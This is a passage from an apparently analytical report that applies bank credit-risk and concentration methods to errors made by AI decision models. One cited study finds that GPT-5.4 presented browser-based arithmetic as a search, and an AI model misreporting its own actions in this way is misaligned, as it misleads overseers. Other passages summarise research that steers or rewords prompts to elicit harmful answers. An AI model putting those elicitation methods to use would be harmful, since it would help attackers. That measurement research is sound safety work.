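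De Silva and colleagues report a much higher correlation, between 0.87 and 0.91. Their figure seems to measure how reliably a rule's average score reflects the model's ability on that rule. It can't be the correlation between pairs of answers, because a model would then get nearly all the questions under a rule right or nearly all of them wrong, and on average only 19% of rules fell near either extreme. With 45 questions per rule, a pairwise correlation of 0.2 gives a reliability of 0.92. On this reading, the 5,180 questions in their calculation are equivalent to about 530 independent ones, rather than the 130 they give.

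Another test by De Silva and colleagues suggests why errors cluster by rule. They inverted the conditions in some questions so that the original answer became wrong, and the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. It apparently recognised the rule but did not check the new conditions. The refund model makes the same kind of mistake when it keeps paying cash after the retailer changes its policy on sale items.

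If errors under the same rule have a correlation of 0.2, the correlation across the whole refund class can be much lower. Suppose refunds fall under ten equally common rules and errors under different rules are unrelated. Only one pair of refunds in ten shares a rule, so the average correlation across the class is 0.02. Assuming that errors are unrelated across rules is optimistic, because a model update could affect all ten rules together.

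Also, a benchmark like this one shows which rules a model finds hard at only one moment. If the model always misreads the same rule and the mix of requests stays the same, the company pays for that misreading every year, which raises the average error rate but produces no bad years. Bad years come from changes in what the model gets wrong, which a new policy or a new version of the model can cause. The benchmark figure is most relevant to the first year after a switch, when the company doesn't yet know which rules the new model will misread.

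The layout of the input can also be a shared cause of errors. Ding shuffled the order of the answers in 48 science questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, chose option D only about 16% of the time, although D was correct in a quarter of them. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle, though with so few questions the margins of error overlap. A company that rearranged the fields on its refund form might alter thousands of decisions in the same way.

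There is less evidence on whether errors cluster by prompt or input source. *Who Gets Named* (2026) ran 120 prompts five times on each of four models and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The study measured the content of the answers, not their accuracy, and it pooled the four models. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to adjust accuracy estimates when several texts come from the same person, a problem that also arises when a company receives many invoices from one supplier.

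There seems to be no published figure for clustering by model version, which matters most to a company whose supplier keeps updating the model. Ding's course data cannot provide one because nobody logged which version of GPT-4.1 produced each answer.

### From latent to pairwise correlation

Li and Hai's 0.6 is a latent correlation, and the 0.2 from the maintenance questions is a pairwise one. To convert the first kind into the second, let p be the error rate and let J be the probability that two hidden scores with the given latent correlation both fall below the threshold Φ⁻¹(p). Then

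pairwise correlation = (J − p²) / (p × (1 − p)).

J is the chance that both decisions are wrong. If errors were independent, J would equal p². The conversion depends heavily on how rare errors are.

| Latent correlation | Pairwise, 20% error rate | Pairwise, 1% error rate | Pairwise, 0.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
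| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The pairwise 0.009 for refunds, at a latent correlation of 0.20, looks negligible but isn't in a class of a million decisions. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people in each neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike. They calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

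effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × pairwise correlation).

For a million refunds and a correlation of 0.009, the denominator is about 9,100, so the million refunds give as much information as roughly 110 independent ones. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the effective sample size can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however large n is, so ten million refunds in the same year would also be worth about 110.

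With 110 independent decisions and an error rate of 0.2%, the chance of no errors is 80%. The company will see errors because it makes a million decisions, but one year's error rate is a very poor estimate of the long-run average.

The formula also applies to tests that companies run before they deploy a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that testers often build prompts from a modest number of templates. If each template produces 25 prompts and the responses to them have a correlation of 0.1, the test is only as informative as one with 29% as many independent prompts. Both inputs are illustrative, but a company that tested its refund model on 10,000 variations of 400 requests should expect a similar loss.

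### Estimating the correlation from a company's own records

The company can estimate the correlation in three ways, all of which need a checked random sample of decisions from each period.

The most direct method is to count pairs. The company groups the checked refunds into batches that might share a cause, such as the same week or the same policy clause. It then finds the share of pairs within a batch in which both decisions were wrong, and uses that share in place of J in the conversion formula. If refund errors were independent, both decisions would be wrong in about 4 pairs per million. At a latent correlation of 0.20, the figure is 22 per million. A weekly sample of 1,000 refunds contains about half a million pairs, so at that correlation the company would expect an average of 11 double errors a week instead of two. Most weeks would produce none, but a single week with 20 errors in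 the sample would produce 190, so the estimate depends mostly on the few worst batches.

The choice of batch also determines which shared causes the company can find. Comparing weekly batches will reveal a fault that comes and goes within weeks. But a fault that lasts all year affects every week equally, so comparing weeks within that year will show no clustering.

Alternatively, the company can compare error rates between periods. It takes the variance of the period error rates, subtracts the variance that chance would produce in samples of that size, and divides the remainder by p × (1 − p), as with the maintenance rules. This works only if the sample in each period is large enough. With 500 checked refunds a period, chance alone gives the period error rates a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, as large as the average error rate. With 5,000, it falls to 0.06 points.

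The company should apply this calculation to the model's errors, not its answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) compares the variance in five models' votes with the variance expected if they voted independently. The ratio was 3.1, which would make the five models equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. But good models also vote alike when they are right, so a ratio based on votes overstates how much their errors coincide.

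Finally, the company can fit the single-factor model. Düllmann, Küll and Kunisch (2008), in *Estimating asset correlations from stock prices or default rates*, describe two ways of doing this for loans. One uses the fact that, if the model is right, the values Φ⁻¹(error rate) for the different periods follow a bell curve with variance ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the latent correlation. So the company converts each period's error rate with Φ⁻¹ and calculates the variance v of the results. The estimates are

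latent correlation = v / (1 + v)

average error rate = Φ( √(1 − latent correlation) × mean of the converted rates ).

This method fails if any period has no errors, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. It therefore can't be used for the 500 supplier contracts, where most months would have no errors. The other method is to match *moments*. The company calculates the average error rate and the average squared error rate over its history, then searches for the latent correlation at which the model would produce both.

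### Why short histories make the correlation look low

Suppose that refunds have a true latent correlation of 0.20 and a true error rate of 0.2%, and that the company keeps records for five years. If the common factor takes the values +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 in those years, the model gets about 100, 260, 650, 1,500 and 3,280 refunds wrong. A year at least as bad as the worst of these happens about one time in six. This record is not unusual, since about 40% of five-year records contain no worse year.

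Applying the fitting formula to these five years gives a latent correlation of 0.11 and an average error rate of 0.12%. Both are too low, solely because the company measured for too few years. With these estimates, the bad-year formula gives a loss of $1.7 million, a little over a third of the true $4.7 million.

Credit researchers have known about this bias for decades. Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, tested the usual estimators, including both described above, and found large biases at realistic sample sizes. Düllmann and colleagues measured the size of the downward bias, which they say an earlier paper by Gordy and Heitfield had detected. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 histories of 5,000 borrowers. The table shows the average estimate when 0.5% of borrowers default in an average year.

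| Years of history | True 0.10, moments | True 0.10, fitted curve | True 0.25, moments | True 0.25, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.154 | 0.182 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.182 | 0.194 |
| 40 | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.207 | 0.200 |

When the true correlation is 0.25, the moment method's estimates from five years of data average about half that, and the average is still too low with forty years. Individual estimates also vary a lot, with a typical error of around half the true correlation for five years of data. In these simulations, the bias at a true correlation of 0.25 was worst at the lowest default rate, 0.5%, and refund errors are rarer than that.

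The bias arises mainly because the evidence for correlation lies in the rare bad years, and a short history often contains none. The average also has to be estimated from the same history, so a run of good years lowers it and makes each year look closer to normal than it was. Frei and Wunsch (2018), in *Moment Estimators for Autocorrelated Time Series and their Application to Default Correlations*, show that the moment method itself adds to the bias. It infers the correlation from the average squared rate, and the relationship between the two is curved, so a history with too few bad years lowers the estimate by more than a history with too many raises it.

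Frei and Wunsch also show that the bias grows when neighbouring periods resemble each other. Between 1981 and 2016, default rates for companies that Standard & Poor's rated B had a correlation of 46.5% from one year to the next, so ten years of such data contain fewer than ten independent observations of the economy. They add a correction to the estimate, which is larger when the history is shorter and when successive periods are more alike.

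A company's records of its AI probably have the same feature. If an update introduces a fault, every month until the next update will be worse, so twelve months under two versions of a model may be closer to two observations than twelve. Splitting the year into weeks would add little information unless faults come and go that quickly.

The problem is worse for AI than for loans because suppliers now replace models within months. Car loans change slowly, so a bank can collect twenty years of defaults on them. A company might use one model for six months and then switch to a successor that misreads different rules. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, which suggests that some of the old record still applies to the successor, but doesn't show how much.

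Gordy and Heitfield found that assuming a relationship between the parameters of different credit grades gives much better estimates than treating each grade separately. The company could likewise assume that refunds, invoices and address changes have the same latent correlation, and estimate it from all three. This would make the estimate less noisy, but if one model handles all three classes, its bad months affect all of them, so the company gains fewer separate observations than it might think.

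Banks can also estimate correlation from share prices. Düllmann and colleagues found that two years of weekly share prices for 50 companies gave a typical error of 0.015 when the true correlation was 0.10, about a quarter of the error from five years of defaults. Share prices give more data because they move every week, while defaults are rare. To do the same for AI decisions, a company would need a measure of how close the model came to being wrong on each decision. One candidate is how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Ding tested this and found a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.59 between a model's agreement with itself and its correctness. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

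### Replaying old cases through a new model

A company that switches models can run its old refund requests through the new one before it goes live. With three years of requests, it would have an error rate for every month of that period on the new model's first day. All of those rates come from one model, so version changes don't affect the comparison between months. The company can check whether errors cluster by policy clause, supplier or form layout, and which of the old model's mistakes the new one repeats. It can also alter the cases, as De Silva and colleagues did by inverting the conditions, to test whether the model responds to what a rule says or merely recognises it.

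Replaying past requests doesn't add to the number of separate shocks in the record. Three years of requests contain only those years' policy changes and fraud attempts, however many models the company runs them through, and they don't include the next policy change. A replay also won't show how customers would have responded to the new model, such as whether fraudsters would have probed it for weaknesses, or reveal faults in the live system, such as a broken link to the order database.

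The record of correct answers may be wrong as well. If the old model paid a refund that it should have refused and nobody noticed, the records show that payment as correct. The replay will mark the new model wrong for refusing it. Worse, if both models share the mistake, the replay will count it as two correct decisions. The company has to recheck the old answers, at least in a sample and wherever the two models disagree.

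A new model may also have seen the old cases during training. Spiro tested models available in 2025 on questions from as far back as 2019, and flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain and right. Without those questions, GPT-4o's average squared error rose from 0.183 to 0.242, though the filter must have exaggerated the difference because it removed only questions that the models got right. The average correlation between the models' errors hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.78, so leakage in that study distorted the error rate more than the correlation. A company's private refund records are less likely to be in a model's training data than public forecasting questions, but the company can cause the same problem by tuning its instructions on the cases it later uses for the replay. It should keep some cases out of the tuning and use those for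 the replay. It should also log the exact version of the model behind every decision so that it can later compare versions.

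## How can rare, very large losses be estimated?

The invented company's refund figures assume that every wrong refund costs $100, but some could cost far more. Suppose about once in a million requests, the model copies part of the order number into the amount field and pays the customer tens of thousands of dollars. At a million refunds a year, this would happen about once a year. To add such overpayments to the loan-book calculation, the company has to estimate how often they happen and how large they are. Checking a sample of a few thousand decisions won't help much, because the sample will probably contain no such overpayments.

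### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the company tests the model on n independent requests and sees no overpayment. If the true overpayment rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the company can rule out any rate that would give this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

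| Requests tested, no overpayments | Highest rate not ruled out | Overpayments a year at that rate | Chance that a test this size catches a one-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 95% |

Even if the company replayed three years of refunds and found no overpayment, it could conclude only that the rate is probably no more than one a year. This upper limit is higher if the test requests resemble each other. For example, if 10,000 requests are variations on 400 originals and give as much information as 2,900 independent ones, the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1% of requests.

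AI developers have the same difficulty. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model to write code that checks secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 attempts before this training and 2,000 after it, the model typically produced no insecure code, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Measuring the two failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts.

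One or two failures are also too few for a precise estimate. Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million fault, that means 100 million requests, or a century of refunds at a million a year. Testing can instead focus on the kinds of question that a model tends to fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, and reports standard errors of about 1% of the rate. Random sampling would need between 10 million and 100 million questions for the same precision.

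### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures still provides some information about the risk of failure, because the model comes closer to failing on some requests than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that never appeared in testing. For each test request, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that the highest score should rise by a constant amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. So they fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

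Suppose the worst of 100 refund requests has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of producing an overpayment, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. This tenfold increase in requests divides −log p by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this pattern holds, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again, and the forecast chance for the worst request is 0.2% in 10,000 requests, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million. A company that handles a million requests a year, and saw no overpayments when it tested 1,000, would therefore expect to receive at least one request a year with about a 1-in-15 chance of producing an overpayment.

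Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

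For a loan book, the worst request matters less than the total number of failures. The study's closest measure of that total is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers every request once. This chance could be high even when no single request was likely to fail. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

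The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests, the same increase as from 1,000 test refunds to a year's million. All the forecasts assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as the test requests. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines the effect of gaps in the test set. The method usually forecasts too many failures, which is the safer direction, but it can forecast too few if the test set misses a rare kind of request on which the model often fails. For example, if only one supplier's order numbers look like dollar amounts, and the test contains none of that supplier's orders, the ten highest scores will provide no information about those orders.

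### Making the failure common on purpose

In *importance sampling*, researchers build a version of the model that fails often, count its failures, and correct for how much more likely they made each one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers much more often. They find the average difference between the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on harmful and harmless examples, and add that difference to the activations while the model writes. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those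 answers. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate that the original model answers harmfully 1 time in 10,000. Ordinary sampling, with 500 answers from the original model, would probably find no harmful ones.

They tested this on five open models and 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

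The method can give badly wrong estimates if the unsafe version makes only some of the original's failures more common. Suppose the refund model overpays in two ways, by copying the order number and by paying twice, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. The unsafe version copies order numbers one time in five but pays twice no more often than before. In about 97% of runs, 500 samples will include no double payment, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In most of the other runs, the samples will include one double payment with a weight of 1, which makes the estimate about 20 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many runs, but the company will probably do only one.

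In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events by adjusting a model's weights until the target event becomes common. They limit the adjustment when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of runs. The events tested were as rare as one in a billion, but they were simple and checkable, such as whether particular tokens appeared in the text, and the models were small. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn that existing estimators can collapse to zero or become biased for the rarest failures.

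Reichherzer and colleagues combine this approach with extrapolation. If training made a failure rare, they reverse the change it made to the model's word probabilities and continue past the original model until the failure is common. From the failures in one batch of about 1,000 checked attempts, they estimate the failure rate and how fast it falls toward the trained model, then extend that line to the trained model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate they had measured directly, down to rates of about 1 in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate than extending the line for one-line answers, which fail in a single way, but extending the line avoided reweighting's largest errors on longer pieces of code that fail in several ways.

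All these estimates also depend on how people word their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each harmful request. For one request, rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary customers might rarely use the bad wording, but a fraudster who found it would use it repeatedly, so a one-in-a-million estimate holds only if nobody is searching for the failure.

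### When the company can't see inside the model

Importance sampling needs the model's weights, or at least the probabilities it gives to every possible next word. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has neither.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and a way of scoring how bad each one is. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the worst answers, which sets a cutoff score that about a tenth of all prompts exceed. It then makes small changes to those 100 prompts, rejecting any change whose answer scores below the cutoff, until there are 1,000 prompts again. The worst 100 of these are about as bad as the worst 1% of all prompts. Each further round reaches answers ten times rarer, and the estimated probability of a very bad answer is the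 product of the shares of prompts above the cutoff in each round.

The main test scored each answer by its length, since a runaway answer wastes computing time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers in the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate used 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with as many would have found about one such answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts.

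These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts come from a small open model that turns random numbers into text. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models. They checked the method against direct sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed.

For refunds, the amount overpaid would be a natural score. The method has to reach large failures through smaller ones, so it could work if the model sometimes overpays by $10, less often by $100 and occasionally by $1,000. If the model instead copies an order number into the refund amount, it jumps straight from a correct refund to a huge one, and the early rounds would find no smaller overpayments to build on.

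### Replaying real conversations at scale

OpenAI's method is similar to replaying old refund requests and does not need an unsafe model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. Another model labels each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use the share of answers with each label to forecast how often that misbehaviour will occur after release, then check the forecast against real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

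OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay's forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Among misbehaviours that OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts also cover and that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. But the replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor, because many rates barely changed.

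The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Similarly, if a company's refund model looks up orders in a live database, a replay will measure the wrong error rate unless it returns the same results, including the occasional failed lookup.

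OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it can't measure the one-in-a-million overpayment. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the imbalance, which is importance sampling applied to requests instead of answers.

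### From how often to how much

The company needs to know how large overpayments are as well as how often they happen, because their sizes vary. Banks have a similar problem with *operational losses*, which come from fraud, system failures and clerical mistakes. They estimate these losses with the *loss distribution approach*. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this method suits AI agents better than the loan formula does, because harmful actions are rare and severe and have no stable base rate.

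One way to estimate rare, very large losses is to simulate a year many times. For each simulated year, the method draws the number of loss events, usually from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur. It draws the size of each event from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. The sum of the sizes is that year's loss. After 100,000 simulated years, the 100th-largest total is roughly the loss that the company exceeds once in 1,000 years on average.

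Suppose that the company expects one overpayment a year, never smaller than $10,000, and that the chance an overpayment exceeds x dollars is (10,000/x)^a. The tail exponent a sets how quickly large overpayments become rare, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

| Tail exponent | Median overpayment | Average overpayment | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $14,000 | $20,000 | $0.34 million |
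| 1.5 | $16,000 | $30,000 | $1.03 million |
| 1.1 | $19,000 | $110,000 | $5.4 million |

A typical overpayment is much the same in every row, but the bad year is 16 times worse in the last row than in the first. In the last row, a fault that happens once a year could cost more than the $4.7 million the company might lose on ordinary refund errors in a one-in-1,000 year. The company could not tell from its records which row applied. With ten overpayments on record and a true exponent of 1.5, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so exponents of 1.1 and 2.0 would both be plausible.

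An accurate size distribution matters more here than an accurate rate. If the exponent is 1.5 and overpayments are three times as common as the company thinks, the bad-year loss about doubles. If the rate is right but the exponent is 1.1, the loss is five times as large.

The company can avoid the problem by capping the size of each refund. Suppose its payment software, which the model can't override, blocks any refund above $20,000. If overpayments average one a year, the chance of more than five in a year is below 1 in 1,000. The bad-year loss from overpayments is then at most $100,000, whatever the exponent.

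### When frequency, severity and reach get worse together

In its basic form, the loss distribution approach draws the number of events independently of their sizes. This is wrong if bad years have both more errors and larger losses per error. The definitions of Nagaraj and Lee's three factors help explain how this can happen.

The probability of a harmful action covers a whole session with the agent. If each step has a chance h of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the company can't recover. The recoverable share is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then putting it right. The invented company notices half its wrong refunds in time and gets the money back on 40% of those, so it recovers a fifth. Reach is how much the agent's action could affect, such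 as the number of accounts it can open. Nagaraj and Lee compare reach to an unused credit line, which borrowers in trouble tend to draw on. Likewise, an attacker may use permissions that the agent has never needed.

Under their formula, doubling the number of steps always less than doubles the probability of harm, although they say the probability rises "super-linearly" when h is small. At h = 0.4%, it is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. It would rise faster than the number of steps only if h grew during the session, for example because early mistakes led to later ones. A footnote by Angell and colleagues contains a related slip. It equates the probability of at least one failure in a million queries, at a one-in-a-million failure rate, with the average number of failures, which is 1. The probability is 63%.

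Their simulation showed that multiplying separate averages understates the loss when the factors get worse together. The gap could be large for refunds. Suppose that in nine years out of ten the refund model makes 1,000 errors that cost $80 each. In the tenth year fraudsters exploit a fault, and it makes 11,000 errors that cost $280 each. The yearly averages are 2,000 errors and $100 an error, which multiply to $200,000. But the true average loss is $380,000 a year, because the most expensive errors come in the year with the most errors. The company can correct the expected loss by dividing its total losses by its total errors, which gives $190 an error, but this average doesn't show how large the loss is in the tenth year.

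In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, attacks made up 3% of sessions but 98% of the worst 1%. An attack raised the chance of at least one harmful action in 12 steps from 4.7% to 91%. It also made irreversible transfers more likely, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against these.

Nagaraj and Lee's 99.9th-percentile loss of about $373,000 depends on chosen parameters and covers only a single session, so a company with a million sessions a year would exceed it about 1,000 times a year. At the simulated average loss of $1,775 a session, that company would lose nearly $1.8 billion a year, and no company would keep such an agent running. To get a yearly figure to compare with the refund book, the company would have to add up losses across sessions, allowing for attacks that arrive together. They explore a version of that problem in a separate simulation of a fleet of agents.

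A company could replace some of the chosen numbers with its own estimates. It could use the methods for rare behaviour to estimate the chance of harm at each step, and its refund records to estimate how much money it usually gets back. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate, because it depends on what attackers stand to gain and what they have learned about the model. Nagaraj and Lee point out that past attacks set no upper limit on future ones.

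## How much should rest on one model?

A company that can't estimate how often its AI model will fail badly can still limit how much it has at stake when the model does fail. Banks similarly cap what they lend to any one borrower. They need the cap as well as the bad-year formula because the formula assumes a very large number of small loans and so doesn't account for the risk of one huge loan.

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard caps a bank's exposure to any one borrower at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The cap is 15% for exposures between the world's most systemically important banks. Banks must report any exposure of 10% or more to their supervisor. The cap applies to the amount at risk after deducting certain kinds of collateral and guarantee. It does not depend on the borrower's chance of default, so a bank with $1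 billion of Tier 1 capital can have no more than $250 million at risk with any one company, however safe.

A cap is useful for delegated decisions because it doesn't require an error rate or a correlation. Suppose the invented company could lose $20 million and stay in business. Under the banks' 25% cap, it could have no more than $5 million resting on one model. But its model handles refunds and contracts with a combined exposure of $120 million a year, or 24 times the cap. The cap would let the model decide 50,000 refunds a year and no contracts. That is too strict, because the $120 million assumes the model gets every decision wrong for a year, and the company would stop using it before then.

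### Exposure before detection

A more sensible figure to cap is the exposure before detection, meaning the most the company could lose before somebody notices a fault and stops it:

exposure before detection = decisions per day × days until an error is noticed × loss per error.

This is the D × k from Christiano's definition of low stakes. If the company takes 30 days to notice a fault, D × k is 2,740 × 30 × $100, or about $8.2 million, for refunds and about $1.6 million for contracts. In total, $9.9 million rests on one model, nearly twice the cap. The company could get under the cap by delegating less or by noticing faults within 15 days.

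Staff can often notice faults in refunds faster at little cost. Suppose they check 100 random refunds a day and investigate whenever they find three or more errors. At the usual error rate of 0.2%, they would have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the model began misreading an additional 2% of requests, they would have a 38% chance of catching the fault each day and a 96% chance of catching it within a week. A fault that affected only one refund in 1,000 would go unnoticed for about nine months on average, but would cost only about $78,000 over that period.

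Other mistakes take much longer to show, however many decisions the company checks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, cites the property company Zillow, which wrote off $304 million on homes that its Zillow Offers algorithm had decided to buy. A company that overpays for a house may not find out until it tries to sell, and by then it may have bought many more on the same reasoning. If bad terms in the invented company's contracts came to light only at renewal a year later, the exposure before detection would be the full $20 million, more than twice the figure for refunds.

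### Which decisions count as one borrower?

A bank could evade a cap on lending to a single borrower by lending to ten companies that all depend on each other. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to treat borrowers as one if the failure of any of them would very likely cause the others to fail. Borrowers are connected if one controls the other or depends on it economically. Holding more than half of a company's votes automatically counts as control. A landlord who gets at least half of its income from one tenant is economically dependent on that tenant. Two companies that borrow most of their money from the same lender also count as connected if neither could replace that lender.

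A bank doesn't have to treat two borrowers as one if it can show its supervisor that one could survive the other's default by finding new partners or funding in time. Supervisors find groups of linked borrowers hard to identify, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Even after banks establish that borrowers are linked, they don't always add those borrowers' loans together.

The same test works for AI. The company can ask whether two classes of decisions share a part that would make both go wrong if it were faulty, and whether the company could replace that part in time.

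| Shared by both classes | A fault that could affect both | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An update changes how the model reads exceptions | A different model for one class |
| Supplier | A flaw in training affects every model the supplier sells | A tested model from another supplier |
| Prompt | Both prompts include the same out-of-date policy summary | Prompts that different people write and review |
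| Data source | The customer database returns old account details | A second record to compare against |
| Checking model | The checker approves mistakes it would make itself | Staff who check a random sample |

Some of these faults have already happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025 to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Every business using that version would have seen its model's behaviour change at the same time. The shared part may also be the software around the model. Trout and colleagues describe a security flaw that affected all the agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce product.

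Trout and colleagues say that most developers keep a backup model from another supplier, so one supplier's failure wouldn't stop every application at once. A backup is a good defence against an outage, which everyone notices immediately, but a much weaker one against wrong answers, because the company won't switch until it knows the answers are wrong.

The company could treat a checking model the way the Basel rule treats a guarantor. If a guarantee reduces a bank's exposure to a borrower, the bank must add the guaranteed amount to its exposure to the guarantor. Similarly, if the company assumes that a checking model catches 90% of wrong refunds, it should move 90% of the $8.2 million, or $7.4 million, from the refund model to the checker. If the same model does both jobs, the full $8.2 million still rests on it.

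### An index of concentration

A cap applies to one model at a time. To measure concentration across all its models with one number, the company can use the *Herfindahl index*, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 1 if one model has the whole share and 0.1 if ten models have equal shares.

Refunds make up five-sixths of the company's $120 million exposure and contracts make up one-sixth. The concentration index across decision classes is (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 0.72. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal parts that would give the same concentration, which is about 1.4 here. The index across models is 1.0 because one model makes every decision.

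The 0.72 understates the company's concentration, because a single bad update could spoil both kinds of decision. The index has to group decisions that can fail together. The company can't know in advance which shared part will fail, so it should calculate the index for each row of the table above. An index of 1.0 for suppliers or data sources would be as worrying as one for models.

The index can also improve without making the company much safer. If the company moved its contracts to another supplier's model, the index by model would fall from 1.0 to 0.72, but the refund model would still have $8.2 million resting on it at a 30-day delay, over the $5 million cap. If it split everything equally between two versions of the same model, the index by version would be 0.5, even though both versions would probably misread many of the same rules.

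### What sharing a model does to a fleet

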